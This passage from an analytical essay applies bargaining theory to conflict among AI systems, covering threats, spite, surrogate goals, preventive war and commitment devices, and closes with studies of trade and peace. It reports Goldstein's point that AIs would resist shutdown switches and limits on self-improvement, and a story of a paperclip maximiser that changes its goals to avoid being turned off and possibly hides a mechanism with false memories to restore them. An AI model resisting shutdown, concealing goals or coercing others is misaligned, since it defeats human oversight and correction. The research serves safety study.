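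We can infer little from Powell's argument about how often people fight over indivisible goods in practice. Toft argues that indivisible issues and very long time horizons may explain a good part of the violence since the end of the Cold War, including Russia's two wars in Chechnya. Some parties may also find the lottery unacceptable. For example, people who consider it sacrilege to gamble for a shrine would not value a 50% chance of getting it at half the shrine's worth.

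### Paying the loser

Complementary demands can help here, because the winner can compensate the loser with a good that the loser values more than the winner does. Suppose A wins the draw and also owns land that B values nine times as much as A does. A gives B land worth 0.45 to B and only 0.05 to A. B then has more than the 0.4 it would expect from fighting for the prize, and A keeps 0.95. If they had valued the land equally, A would have given up 0.45 and kept 0.55.

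The payment prevents war only if B would lose it by fighting. If A gives B the land permanently, B can keep it and still fight for the prize. A would do better to lease B the land for as long as B keeps the peace, but B then has to trust A not to end the lease.

Nothing can compensate an agent that wants only the prize, and people sometimes behave like such agents. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, a brain-imaging study of a militant group's supporters, cites behavioural research in which material incentives had less influence when sacred values were at stake. *What Sustains Wars* warns that trying to buy off devoted fighters could backfire. But Sosis cites evidence that symbolic concessions with little economic value, such as apologies, matter a lot in these conflicts. So it may be possible to compensate the parties, but only with something they care about.

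### Goals about what others do

A peaceful division also depends on each side letting the other do as it likes with its share. Some goals rule this out. An AI that wants no animal to suffer anywhere will object if its neighbour tests medicines on animals, even if the neighbour does so only on its own land.

In the two-good example, A gets 0.9 from a peaceful division and 0.4 from war. Let $h$ be the amount by which B's use of its share lowers A's payoff. Peace is then worth $0.9 - h$ to A, so A prefers war once $h$ is above 0.5.

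This threshold assumes that B's conduct no longer matters to A if A loses the war. That is right for a nuisance, such as a neighbour whose computers warm the streams in A's wetlands, because once A has lost the wetlands there is nothing left to spoil. It is wrong for a goal about the whole world. If B wins, the animal tests continue, and they count against A's goal just as much as before. If A wins with probability $p$, war is then worth $p - 0.1 - (1 - p)h$ to A, and A prefers it only when

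$$h > \frac{1 - p}{p}.$$

With even chances, $h$ would have to be above 1, which is more than A could gain by owning everything. If A has an 80% chance of winning, $h$ only has to be above 0.25. A goal about the whole world is therefore most likely to lead to war when the AI that has it expects to win. An evenly matched AI has reason to be cautious, especially if B would run more tests once it owned everything.

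The two can instead bargain over B's conduct if B can change it without giving up too much. Suppose A has an 80% chance of winning and $h$ is 0.6. Peace is worth 0.3 to A and war is worth 0.58, while B expects only 0.1 from war. If B can test its medicines on simulated tissue, and doing so lowers its payoff by 0.1, A gets 0.9 and B gets 0.8, which is much better for both than war. If B has no alternative to animals, it could halve its work, which would give A 0.6 and B 0.45. But if A minds one test as much as a million and B can't make any medicines without tests, there is no deal, because B would have to give up everything and would rather fight.

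In these deals B gives way because A might attack. If A is not prepared to fight, it has to compensate B for changing, and opposite tastes make that harder. Suppose $h$ is 0.3 and B would lose 0.1 by changing. A owns only X, and all of X is worth just 0.1 to B, so A would have to give up everything it has to avoid a loss of 0.3. If both also needed energy, A could instead give B an amount of energy worth 0.1 to each of them. A shared input usually gives AIs something to fight over, but here it also makes compensation easier.

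Forethought is hopeful about bargains of this kind. If most people cared little about the welfare of digital minds, and treating them well were cheap, a minority that did care could pay for large improvements. But a majority doesn't have to bargain if it can ban what it dislikes. The essay compares this to psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries prohibit even though a minority values them highly and they may do little harm to society.

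### Threats and hostages

An AI that doesn't value a good can destroy it without losing anything it wants, so complementary demands give each AI something it can threaten to destroy. In the two-good example, A has X and B has Y. If A could sabotage Y from a distance, it could threaten to ruin nearly everything B cares about. If A and B had identical tastes, carrying out that threat would destroy something A might have captured for itself.

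But A could demand little ransom, because B owns only Y, and all of Y is worth just 0.1 to A. A can gain more from a threat when both AIs also need a shared input. In the version with energy, Y is worth 0.18 to B, and B also holds half of the energy. If A threatens to destroy Y, B is better off handing over up to 22.5% of all the energy than losing Y, and that 22.5% would be worth 0.18 to A. Threats are thus most tempting when the AIs' demands differ enough that the one making the threat would lose little by carrying it out, but overlap enough that the other has something it wants.

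If B gives in, A gets the energy and nothing is lost. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, they end up in a damaging conflict. This could happen because A misjudged B, or because A had committed itself to punishing any refusal and B had committed itself to never giving in. Clifton warns that better ways of making commitments could increase the losses from conflict, because agents whose threats are credible may be more willing to commit to them.

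In Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill expect large gains from trade between groups with different values, but fear that threats could cancel those gains. In Forethought's summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill calls such trade the most likely route to a future close to the best possible, and names threats as one of three big challenges to it.

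In the essay's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about threats to destroy something good, like A's threat against Y, because they think a threatener can usually exert more pressure, without giving up more itself, by threatening to create something bad.

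They also show how much damage a few threats could do. Suppose that agents spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats and use the other 99% well. If harms and benefits count equally, the future loses two percentage points of its value, one because the resources did no good and one because they did harm. If harms count a hundred times as much as benefits, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, so the future is worse than nothing. Even if nobody carried out a threat, people with good values might lose most of their resources to extortion, since they would be less willing to make threats themselves.

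Laws against blackmail may not solve the problem of threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a legal system could easily define the threats that matter, or that all the groups would agree to a system that did, though they say they have not studied threats in depth.

### Spite

A threat is more credible if the threatener would enjoy carrying it out. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite as a preference for frustrating others' preferences as an end in itself, at least under some conditions. Spite can also target a particular group. A spiteful agent minds a destructive war less because its rival suffers too, and it values winning more because its rival ends up with less.

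Suppose that A and B are spiteful, and each subtracts half of the other's payoff from their own. If they dispute a single divisible good, with even chances of winning a war that costs each of them 0.1, the range of A's shares that both prefer to war shrinks from 0.4–0.6 to about 0.47–0.53. If each subtracted all of the other's payoff, the range would disappear. In the two-good example, where A and B have opposite tastes, the original level of spite narrows the range of A's payoffs that both would accept from 0.4–0.96 to about 0.66–0.93, so a deal is still easy to find.

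Clifton suggests that training could produce spite if it rewards AIs for doing better than their opponents. An agent that is scored on its rank benefits from giving up two points to make a close rival lose three. Developers could look for training environments like this and remove them. However, rivals might offer worse deals to an AI they knew was not spiteful. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* argues that this effect would probably be fairly small, since rivals may not know how spiteful an AI is, and that reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

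### Surrogate goals

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann proposes a way to limit the damage when someone carries out a threat. An agent that might face threats adopts an extra goal that is meaningless in itself, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Suppose B values Y, and A could threaten to destroy it. If B cared as much about preventing the sphere as about keeping Y, A could threaten to make the sphere instead. B might still give in, but if B refused and A carried out the threat, A would make the sphere and leave Y intact.

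Surrogate goals do not stop extortion, and they are hard to get right. A has to believe that B really cares about the sphere, but once B does care, it has a reason to keep this secret. Threatening the sphere should also be about as attractive to A as threatening Y was. If it is more attractive, B invites extortion, and if it is less attractive, A may punish B for adopting the new goal or go back to threatening Y. Having many agents makes this harder still, because if family members each choose a different surrogate goal, a threatener may prefer to threaten something they all care about, such as the life of one of them.

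In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give surrogate goals to older language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the model's user, for example with $100 of hostile advertising. In a second version of each scenario, the person threatens to burn the same amount of money instead. They wanted the model to give in equally often in both versions.

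Explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, and so did a three-step method. The model first checks whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version in a fresh context that doesn't mention surrogate goals. This method also had the fewest side effects. When money was at risk of burning but nobody had made a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most 1–5%, depending on the model. The experiments did not test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and target it.

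Surrogate goals are a special case of what Sauerberg and Oesterheld call safe Pareto improvements. These are agreements that make every outcome of a dispute better for the parties without changing their reasons for acting as they otherwise would. One of their examples is a version of Chicken, a game in which each player either dares or swerves. If both dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The second player can also concede, but normally never would, because conceding gives the first player 8 and the second 0.

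Before playing, the two agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and to act on the result so that each gets half their original payoff plus 2.5. If both write "dare", each now gets −2 instead of −9. If only the first player writes "dare", the second concedes and the first pays back 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. All the payoffs have changed by the same rule, so each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. The players therefore don't have to agree about who would have backed down, a disagreement that can prevent them from settling on a lottery. In randomly generated games, such improvements were available much more often when the players could pay each other. But the players must be able to bind themselves to the agreement before they write anything, since a second player who has written "swerve" would rather swerve and keep 1 than concede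 and trust the first player to pay.

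## Commitment problems and shifts in power

Lotteries, leases and slips of paper can prevent a war only if the parties stand by the results. They all rely on the fourth premise of the argument for peace, that each AI can count on the others to keep a deal. A deal is most likely to fail when one party will later be strong enough to break it.

### Preventive war

A preventive war is one that a declining party starts because it expects to be weaker later. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states would rather have the rising state promise not to exploit its future strength than go to war, but both know the promise will be worthless once that state is dominant. Goldstein gives the example of Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and notes that some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from growing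 stronger.

Powell describes the general mechanism. Two parties share something that yields benefits in every period, and they cannot commit to how they will divide it in the future. Either can use force to secure a share for good, but force destroys some of the value, and the share each could secure changes over time. To keep the peace, the party that is weak now must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could seize today. It can hand over everything it has in the present period, but for later periods it can credibly promise only what it will not be able to take back by force. If its power is going to grow enormously, it can promise very little, and the rival fights while it still can. Powell finds the same pattern in coups and civil wars.

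First-strike advantages work the same way over a much shorter time. A gunslinger who doesn't draw lets the other gain the advantage, and so suddenly loses power even though neither of them is growing stronger. A similar problem arises when the parties dispute something that gives its holder power. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground would have a decisive advantage. If one side gives way in such a dispute, the other becomes stronger and can demand more, so even a small concession may be too dangerous to make. Disputes over energy and computing power are likely to pose this problem for AIs, because an AI can use both to fight as well as to pursue its goals.

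### A worked example

Suppose that A and B share a good that yields benefits worth 1 in each period, and that each values the next period at 0.9 times the present one. The whole stream is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A war imposes a one-time loss of 0.5 on each side, and the winner keeps all the benefits permanently. Each side now has a 0.5 chance of winning, but from the next period on A's chance will be 0.9.

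If B attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5. If B waits, A will be able to expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 = 8.5 from a war, and will not settle for less. That leaves at most 1.5 for B from then on. Even if A hands over everything in the present period, the most that B can count on from peace is

$$1 + 0.9 \times (10 - 8.5) = 2.35.$$

B therefore attacks, and each side expects 4.5. A permanent even split would have given each of them 5, and A would gladly promise one now. But B doesn't believe the promise, because A will be stronger in the next period and could then expect 8.5 by breaking it, so A's coming strength leaves both sides worse off.

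Now suppose they have opposite tastes and share two goods, X and Y, with the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 from the one-period example. Each side holds its favourite, which is worth 0.9 in every period and 9 in all. When A becomes strong, a war will still be worth only 8.5 to it, so it will leave B alone. B can foresee this, so it prefers peace, which is worth 9 to it, to war, which is worth 4.5. Neither side has to promise anything, because A will never want to break the arrangement.

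The result changes again if 80% of the value lies in a shared input such as energy. A's favourite good is then worth only 0.18 per period. Once A is strong, it needs 0.85 per period to stay at peace, so it also takes about 84% of the energy. B keeps its own favourite good and the rest of the energy, which are worth 0.18 + 0.13 = 0.31 per period, or 3.1 in all. Even if B gets everything in the first period, it can count on at most 1 + 0.9 × 3.1 = 3.79, which is less than 4.5, so it attacks. With these numbers, peace is possible only if energy accounts for no more than about 70% of the value.

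| | One good | Two goods, opposite tastes | Opposite tastes and a shared input |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now, to B | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| What B can count on from peace | at most 2.35 | 9 | at most 3.79 |
| Highest future chance of winning for A that B would tolerate | 66% | 100% | 82% |
| Highest chance of winning at which A is content with an even deal | 55% | 95% | 63% |

The last row follows from a simple condition. Let $v$ be what a strong agent gets from peace in each period, as a fraction of what it would get if it owned everything. Let $p$ be its chance of winning, $c$ the one-off cost of war and $\delta$ the value of the next period relative to this one. Peace is worth $v/(1-\delta)$ to the agent and war is worth $p/(1-\delta) - c$, so the agent is content when

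$$p \le v + (1 - \delta)\,c.$$

The last term spreads the cost of the war over all the periods in which the winner would enjoy the prize. Here it is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 per period, so an agent that holds its favourite good is content until its chance of winning exceeds 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95.

Above that point A can make credible threats. If A's chance of winning is 97%, a war is worth 9.2 to A, and B has to hand over a fifth of Y to keep the peace. A then gains 0.02 per period and B loses 0.18. If A is certain to win, it can demand half of Y. B still does better by waiting than by attacking now, since it can count on up to 5.05 from peace. But if B's present chance of winning were 60% instead of 50%, a war now would be worth 5.5 to B, and it would attack. Complementary demands can thus solve a commitment problem without promises, but only if the AIs do not want too much of the same input and the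 stronger one is not almost sure to win.

Patience makes the condition stricter. An AI that valued the next period at 0.99 of this one would be content only up to 90.5%, because it would spread the losses from war over a much longer future. In Thompson's model, a patient AI taxed zinc producers instead of robbing them because it wanted them to keep producing. Patience has the opposite effect here because the winner can enjoy the prize without the loser.

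Opposite tastes also protect against first strikes. If neither side's power is changing but whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.65, a first strike is worth 6.5 − 0.5 = 6. When both sides want the same single good, an even split gives each only 5, so each prefers to strike. When their tastes are opposite, each can hold its favourite good, which is worth 9, so neither wants to strike. With the shared input, an even deal is worth only 5.8 to each side, so both again prefer to strike. No other deal would prevent this, because each side needs at least 6 and the two can get at most 11.6 in total.

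Even with opposite tastes, fear could start a war. If A strikes first, B has only a 35% chance of winning, so the war is worth 3 to B. Peace is worth 9 to B, and striking first is worth 6. If B can be sure of striking first by acting now, it should do so if it thinks A is more than 50% likely to attack, because waiting is then worth less than 6 on average. B might be mistaken about A, and A might have a similar belief about B. A wide range of good deals makes such fears less likely to cause a war, but B could still misread A's goals.

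Opposite tastes also make it safer to give up a source of power. Suppose B owns a hill that is worth almost nothing in itself but would raise A's chance of winning a war to 90%. If the two are dividing a single good, B cannot let A have the hill, because A would then demand 85% of everything. But if each holds its favourite good, B can sell A the hill, because A would have no use for the threats it made possible.

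### Fast and uneven growth

Goldstein argues that humans could not trust AIs to keep a bargain because AIs would keep getting more powerful. One reason is scaling laws, under which language models' errors shrink predictably as developers add data and computing power. AIs should therefore continue to improve as long as investors pay for more of both. Some abilities may also appear abruptly, and Goldstein cites work by Wei and colleagues in which larger models managed tasks that smaller ones could not do at all. A third reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AIs help to improve AIs and each gain speeds up the next.

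Abrupt shifts in power are more dangerous than gradual ones. Goldstein cites Fearon's later finding that rational parties may still be able to bargain their way through a gradual shift. In the one-good example, B gets 4.5 from war. If A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 90% in eight equal steps, one per period, A can credibly leave B up to 5.5, which is more than war offers. If the rise takes four periods, B can count on at most 4.42, slightly less than it gets from war. If the rise happens at once, before A can hand anything over, the most is 1.5. Fast shifts also leave the declining side less time to find allies or a settlement, and Goldstein quotes research suggesting that leaders treat the speed of a shift as a sign of how large it will be.

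The evidence from scaling laws is weaker than the rest of the argument. Scaling laws describe errors in prediction, which are no better a guide to the odds of victory than test scores are. Even a small improvement in test scores might completely change who would win a war, for example by letting an AI break into its rival's weapons, while a large one might hardly affect the outcome.

Goldstein also worries about two bargains that would themselves shift power. Humans might want to stop AIs from improving themselves, or to keep a switch that turns them off, and an AI has reasons to resist both whatever its goals. He sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited right to self-improvement allows a limited shift in power. But a limited shift need not lead to war. In the one-good example, B can tolerate a rise in A's chance of winning to 66%, and A would gain from accepting that limit because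 B would otherwise attack at once. Goldstein's proposal to cap the growth of AI capabilities and rule out recursive self-improvement rests on this reasoning. The other side has to be able to check that the cap is being kept, though, and a better algorithm is much easier to hide than a new power station.

Some of this also applies to AIs facing each other. Each side's chances of winning a war depend on relative growth, so two AIs that improve at the same rate may keep the same chances. Humans can't improve themselves as fast as an AI can, but a rival AI might, by buying the same chips or copying the same methods. The danger is uneven growth. Recursive self-improvement could produce a great deal of it, because an AI that began a month earlier might pull further ahead every day.

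Peace is no safer when the lead keeps changing hands. Suppose that B is ahead, with a 90% chance of winning, and expects the odds to be even again from the next period. War is worth 8.5 to B today. If they share a single good, peace can credibly give B at most 1 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 5.95, so B attacks to lock in its temporary advantage. If each holds its favourite good, B gets 9 from peace and has no reason to attack. Rivals that overtake each other every few months would face this temptation repeatedly, so complementary demands are more valuable to them than to rivals whose strength is stable.

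Another of Goldstein's arguments applies less well to AIs facing each other. He expects humans and AIs to have trouble limiting a war because they would lack focal points, which are obvious places to stop that each side expects the other to recognise. In his illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. A side that fights totally against a restrained opponent gets 0.3 and the opponent gets nothing, so each side does best by matching the other. Human enemies have often drawn the line at a coast, at nuclear weapons or at attacks on civilians. These limits hold partly because both sides have cities and civilians to lose, while an AI may have neither. Two AIs would be more alike, since each would have data centres, power stations and stored copies of itself. They could agree, for example, to spare each other's stored copies. The argument for peace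 relies on the AIs being varied, but very different AIs might lack these similarities, which would make a war between them harder to limit.

### Whether AIs could bind themselves better than states

A state cannot prove what its future leaders will do, but an AI might be able to show a rival the program that determines its actions. Clifton gives this as one reason for optimism in a series of posts written with Martin and DiGiovanni. The simplest case is a prisoner's dilemma between two programs that can read each other's code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes a program from earlier work that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both sides submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching because the other side's program would then defect.

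A preventive war is harder to avoid in this way, because the code has to stay the same while its owner grows stronger. In the one-good example, A must show B a program that will still share the good when A could take nearly all of it, and that will pass the same restraint on to every later version. A would gain if it could make this commitment, because leaving B just over 4.5 would give A almost 5.5, compared with 4.5 if B attacked.

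An AI could make a promise credible by changing its own goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe a paperclip maximiser whose programmers are likely to turn it off. If it promised to look after them, they would realise that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its goal to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and makes its code easier to understand so that they can see the change. This serves its old goal, because it expects to make more paperclips than it would if they turned it off. The change would then tend to last, because an AI judges any further change by its current goals, which now include the programmers' wishes.

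In the story, the AI's earlier self might have planted a hidden mechanism to restore the old goal once the AI is strong enough, along with false memories to conceal it. The AI itself uses a lot of computing power to look for such a mechanism, and a rival would have even more reason to suspect one. Miller and colleagues add that an AI's ability to rewrite its goals makes its reputation less useful. A long record of honesty is weak evidence of how an AI will behave if it can change its goals.

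Clifton names two more obstacles besides the worry that AIs may be able to start a war before they can inspect each other. First, an AI that takes the time to redesign itself so that others can read it may fall behind rivals that don't. This pressure would be strongest early on, when several AIs are developing quickly. Second, some facts may be too complex for even very capable AIs to disclose. If others can learn how willing a civilisation of AIs is to fight only by simulating it in many situations, inspection could require an enormous amount of computation.

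Clifton's first two obstacles both arise early, when power would probably also be shifting fastest. An AI about to overtake its rivals has the most to gain from a credible promise but the least time to construct one. This is a reason to expect the ability to make commitments to help more in keeping peace than in reaching it.

An AI may also not want to disclose everything. Clifton describes a conditional bargain for this case. One side reveals its strength, and a secret weapon that the other could learn to counter, only if the other first commits not to use what it learns. The two then hold a lottery in which each side has the same chance of winning as it would in a war. If such conditional promises are possible, some peaceful solution is always available, so any side that still fails to disclose must be unable to.

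However, knowing more about a rival can sometimes make war more likely. Powell argues that Britain's uncertainty about Hitler's aims held off war in the 1930s, and that Britain became readier to fight as it grew surer that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. An inspection could have a similar effect. Suppose B, in the one-good example, doesn't know whether A's chance of winning will rise to 90% or stay at 50%. A deal can still keep the peace as long as B thinks the rise is no more than about 40% likely. But B attacks if it inspects A and finds that the rise is certain. A therefore has good reason to refuse inspection unless it comes with a way for A to bind itself.

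### Successors that serve two makers

Two AIs could avoid relying on trust by agreeing to a value handshake and building a joint successor. If A and B built a successor now that would permanently split the single good evenly, each would get 5, which is better than 4.5 from war. A's expected growth would no longer threaten B, because the successor would also control the new power. The danger comes during the handover, when A could keep back some of its weapons or computers and grow outside the agreement, leaving B in the same position as before.

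The makers must also agree on what the successor should do. An obvious design maximises a weighted sum of how well each maker does, with fixed weights. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that this can miss a plan that every maker would prefer if the makers have different beliefs. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, whatever its colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead bets on the colour, giving the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

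No fixed pair of weights can produce this result. Critch and Russell show that the successor has to change the weights as it learns, multiplying each maker's weight by the probability that maker gave to what the successor has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1, or nine to one. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 9 × 30 = 270, more than the 9 × 20 + 20 = 200 from splitting it. The maker who predicted better gets more of what it wants, and each maker expects to be the better predictor.

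The same device could help when both AIs are overconfident. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning a war over a single prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, then each expects 0.6 from war. No lottery with agreed odds can give both that much. But they might agree to simulate the war and have the successor give the prize to whoever wins the simulation. Each would then expect 0.7. This works only if both accept that the simulation is a fair test and accounts for any secret strengths behind their confidence.

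Critch and Russell note that the makers must still uphold the contract after the bets settle. The loser will know that it has lost, and if it remains a separate power it may prefer to fight. Critch and Russell also assume that the makers know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account, which may be hard to achieve between rivals that gain by bluffing. Their reason for studying the problem is nonetheless close to Clifton's. If two nations cannot agree on what a jointly owned AI should do, each may race to build its own, leaving less time to make it safe.

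Complementary demands would make a joint successor easier to design, because its makers would have less to decide. A treaty that gives X to one maker and Y to the other needs only a few lines. If both makers mostly want energy, they have to settle how much each will get at every future date, and a small error in the successor's goals could leave one of them much worse off.

### When binding promises collide

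Perfectly reliable promises can themselves cause conflict, such as when two AIs have each committed to accept no less than 55% of the same good. Such a commitment pressures the rival to give way, so each AI has a reason to commit first. Clifton points out that stronger commitments or more openness do not solve this problem, because each AI sometimes has to commit before it knows what the other has committed to.

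DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two AI assistants that must agree on a time for their owners to meet. Each owner gets 3 from meeting in their favourite slot, which is slot 1 for the first owner and slot 2 for the second, and 1 from meeting in either of the other two slots. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. The assistants can read each other's code, so a cautious program might choose its owner's favourite slot but switch to the other owner's favourite if the other program never switches. If each owner expects the other to submit such a program, each does best to submit one that always chooses their own favourite slot. The assistants then choose different slots, and the owners don't meet.

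Their remedy is a program that first works out what would happen if both sides followed their original plans. If the plans clash, and the other program is also willing to renegotiate, both move to an outcome that is better for each, such as slot 3. This fallback doesn't embolden the second owner by rewarding it for refusing slot 1, because slot 3 gives it only 1, the same as it would have got by accepting slot 1.

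DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, more flexible programs guarantee each side at least what it would get in its worst efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no side could do better without another doing worse. The programs exchange lists of outcomes they would accept and choose one that appears on both. Neither side has to know the other's list in advance. But each side must be able to read the other's code exactly and be certain that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

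The guarantee is only as good for each party as that party's worst efficient outcome. In the meeting example, that outcome is worth 1 to each owner, which is much better than 0. If A and B are dividing a single good and either may demand all of it, the worst efficient outcome for each is to get nothing, so the guarantee adds nothing to what they would get by fighting. Rivals could improve the guarantee by ruling out extreme demands beforehand, but that takes another agreement.

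Renegotiation is one way to reach a safe Pareto improvement. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) stresses that such an improvement does not require anyone to predict how the original dispute would have ended.

Early versions required each side to give its representative a different goal and to prove that the representative had it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching what happens. In its example, two countries dispute a sea passage newly free of ice, and each can send its navy or make an announcement. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both make announcements, they share control and each gets 2. If both send their navies, they go to war and each loses 10.

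If each country hopes to get the payoff of 5, they cannot agree on a division, because no outcome gives them more than 7 in total. They can still settle the dispute with slips of paper, as in the game of Chicken, without changing either country's reasons to be bold or cautious. The actions they fix beforehand include some that neither would normally choose but that produce more value in total, such as letting one country control the whole passage. By choosing between such actions at random, they can raise a payoff of 0 to 2 and a payoff of 2 to 3.2, while the payoff of 5 stays the same and a clash of navies does less damage. Outsiders can check that the countries acted as promised, so courts or a damaged reputation could enforce the deal. Rival AIs would not need to read one another's minds to do this, but they would still need some way to penalize broken promises.

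In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld add a scheme that brings in an outsider. It applies to a game of Chicken in which each player loses 9 if both dare, and the two share a total of 6 in every other case. The players agree that if both write "dare", they will choose one of the other outcomes instead of crashing and pay the outsider 24, the value a crash would have destroyed. This still leaves each of them with −9. Before they play, they sell the outsider the right to this payment. If each dares one time in six, they both dare one time in 36, so the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The players keep the proceeds of the sale whatever happens, and their incentives in the game do not change.

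The buyer gains if both players dare, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld must assume that the buyer cannot influence the players. That assumption would be risky in a multipolar AI world, where a third AI could buy the right and try to provoke a quarrel. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also suggest a version without a price, in which two separate pairs of rivals exchange these rights, so that each pair receives whatever the other would otherwise have destroyed. This too would give each pair an interest in the other's conflicts.

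A dispute may have several safe improvements, and the parties can disagree about which to adopt. If they fail to agree, they play the original game. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games (50,000 of each size from three to nine actions per player), allowing payments tended to make the choice between improvements harder to negotiate, because a payment that helps one player comes from the other.

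These methods reduce the damage from clashing demands, but they do not remove the motive for preventive war. All of them require the parties to make binding commitments first, and in the one-good example B attacks because A cannot make one. Once A can make a promise that will still bind it after it grows stronger, an ordinary division of the good is enough to prevent war.

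## What wars and trade among states show

The third premise of the argument for peace is that AI systems fight less often the more they gain from peace. The examples of A and B are invented, so they illustrate how this could happen but not how often it does. States have the longest record of any powerful actors with no common enforcer above them, and political scientists have spent decades testing whether states that trade more fight less. The idea that they do goes back at least to Montesquieu and Kant in the eighteenth century.

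### Whether trading partners fight less

Most of these studies count militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. In *Causes of Peace*, Oneal and Russett (2001) studied nearly 10,000 pairs of states between 1885 and 1992. They measured each pair's trade as a share of national income, using the figure for the less dependent state because it is freer to fight. They estimate that two neighbouring minor powers that trade very little have a 0.86% chance each year of starting a dispute in which soldiers die. For a pair that trades more than 90% of neighbouring pairs, the chance is 0.58%, about a third lower.

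Peace might cause trade instead, because merchants avoid places where they expect fighting. Oneal and Russett therefore tested whether two states' trade over the previous seven years helped predict disputes between them, after accounting for their disputes in those years, and found that it did. The test shows that trade came before peace, but something else, such as gradually improving relations, could have produced both.

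Democracy had a stronger influence than trade. Moving from a low to a high level of democracy lowered the risk of a fatal dispute by 86%, and moving from nearly equal strength to an advantage of about fifty to one lowered it by 71%. The second figure weakens the case that a multipolar world will be peaceful, because such a world consists of rivals of comparable strength.

By contrast, Barbieri (1996) found in *Economic Interdependence* that very close economic ties made disputes between states more likely from 1870 to 1938, while low to moderate ties made them less likely. Trade was most likely to bring peace when the partners depended on each other. Very close ties had no apparent effect on whether wars occurred, but the pairs of states in the study had only 14 wars, compared with 270 disputes, so the study could have missed a small or moderate effect.

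Part of the disagreement may come from geography. Neighbours trade more than distant states and also have more to quarrel about, so trade can appear to cause conflict in a study that ignores distance. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) point out in *Make Trade Not War?* that Barbieri did not control for distance, although Barbieri did account for shared borders.

The trade records are also incomplete. For the decades before each world war, Oneal and Russett (1999), in *The Kantian Peace*, had trade figures for only 61% of pairs of states, and some of those figures were estimates. Missing data also excluded most of the pairs that fought in Korea and Vietnam, and most pairs made up of Israel and an Arab state. Oneal and Russett think this weakened their result, because most of the missing pairs fought and did not trade.

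Later work has not settled the matter. In *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, Russett and Oneal (1999) applied their critics' methods to the years 1950–92 and concluded that trade still reduced conflict. *How the Wealth of Nations Conditions the Liberal Peace* also reports that trade made fatal disputes less likely, whereas democracy did so only above a certain level of wealth. In *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies*, Ward, Siverson and Cao accounted for the influence that pairs of countries have on one another, and tested whether models fitted to part of the data could predict the rest. They found that many often-cited results were overfitted, meaning that the models had captured accidents of the data. On balance, the evidence suggests that trade modestly reduces conflict, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

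### Trade with one partner and trade with everyone

Trade between two countries could make them more peaceful even if growth in world trade generally does not. War with a country mainly interrupts trade with that country. Martin and colleagues estimate that a dispute reduces trade between the two sides by more than 35%, and that this trade takes about 17 years to recover, while their trade with everyone else hardly changes. (Russett and Oneal had earlier estimated a reduction of only 8%.) A country that can buy the same things elsewhere therefore loses less by fighting. In the machine example, if a third AI offered A the same frames on the same terms, A could fight B and still build 45 machines a day instead of 40.

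Martin and colleagues derive this from a bargaining model in which each side has private information about how it would fare in a war and can walk out of any negotiation. Suppose two equally strong countries each expect $W$ from war on average, war would destroy $G$ in total, and $V$ measures how much each side knows that the other does not. Their approximate formula then becomes

$$\text{chance that a dispute ends peacefully} = \left(\frac{G}{2VW}\right)^2,$$

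up to a maximum of 1. If war would destroy twice as much, a peaceful end is four times as likely, as long as it was not already certain. This is a precise version of the third premise, but $G$ includes only the gains that a war with this particular rival would destroy.

They tested the idea on disputes between 1950 and 2000, using each country's trade four years earlier and accounting for distance, alliances, past disputes and many other influences. They then estimated how likely disputes would have been in 2000 if trade had stayed at its 1970 level. The results for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart were as follows.

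| Assumption about trade | Chance of a dispute in a year |
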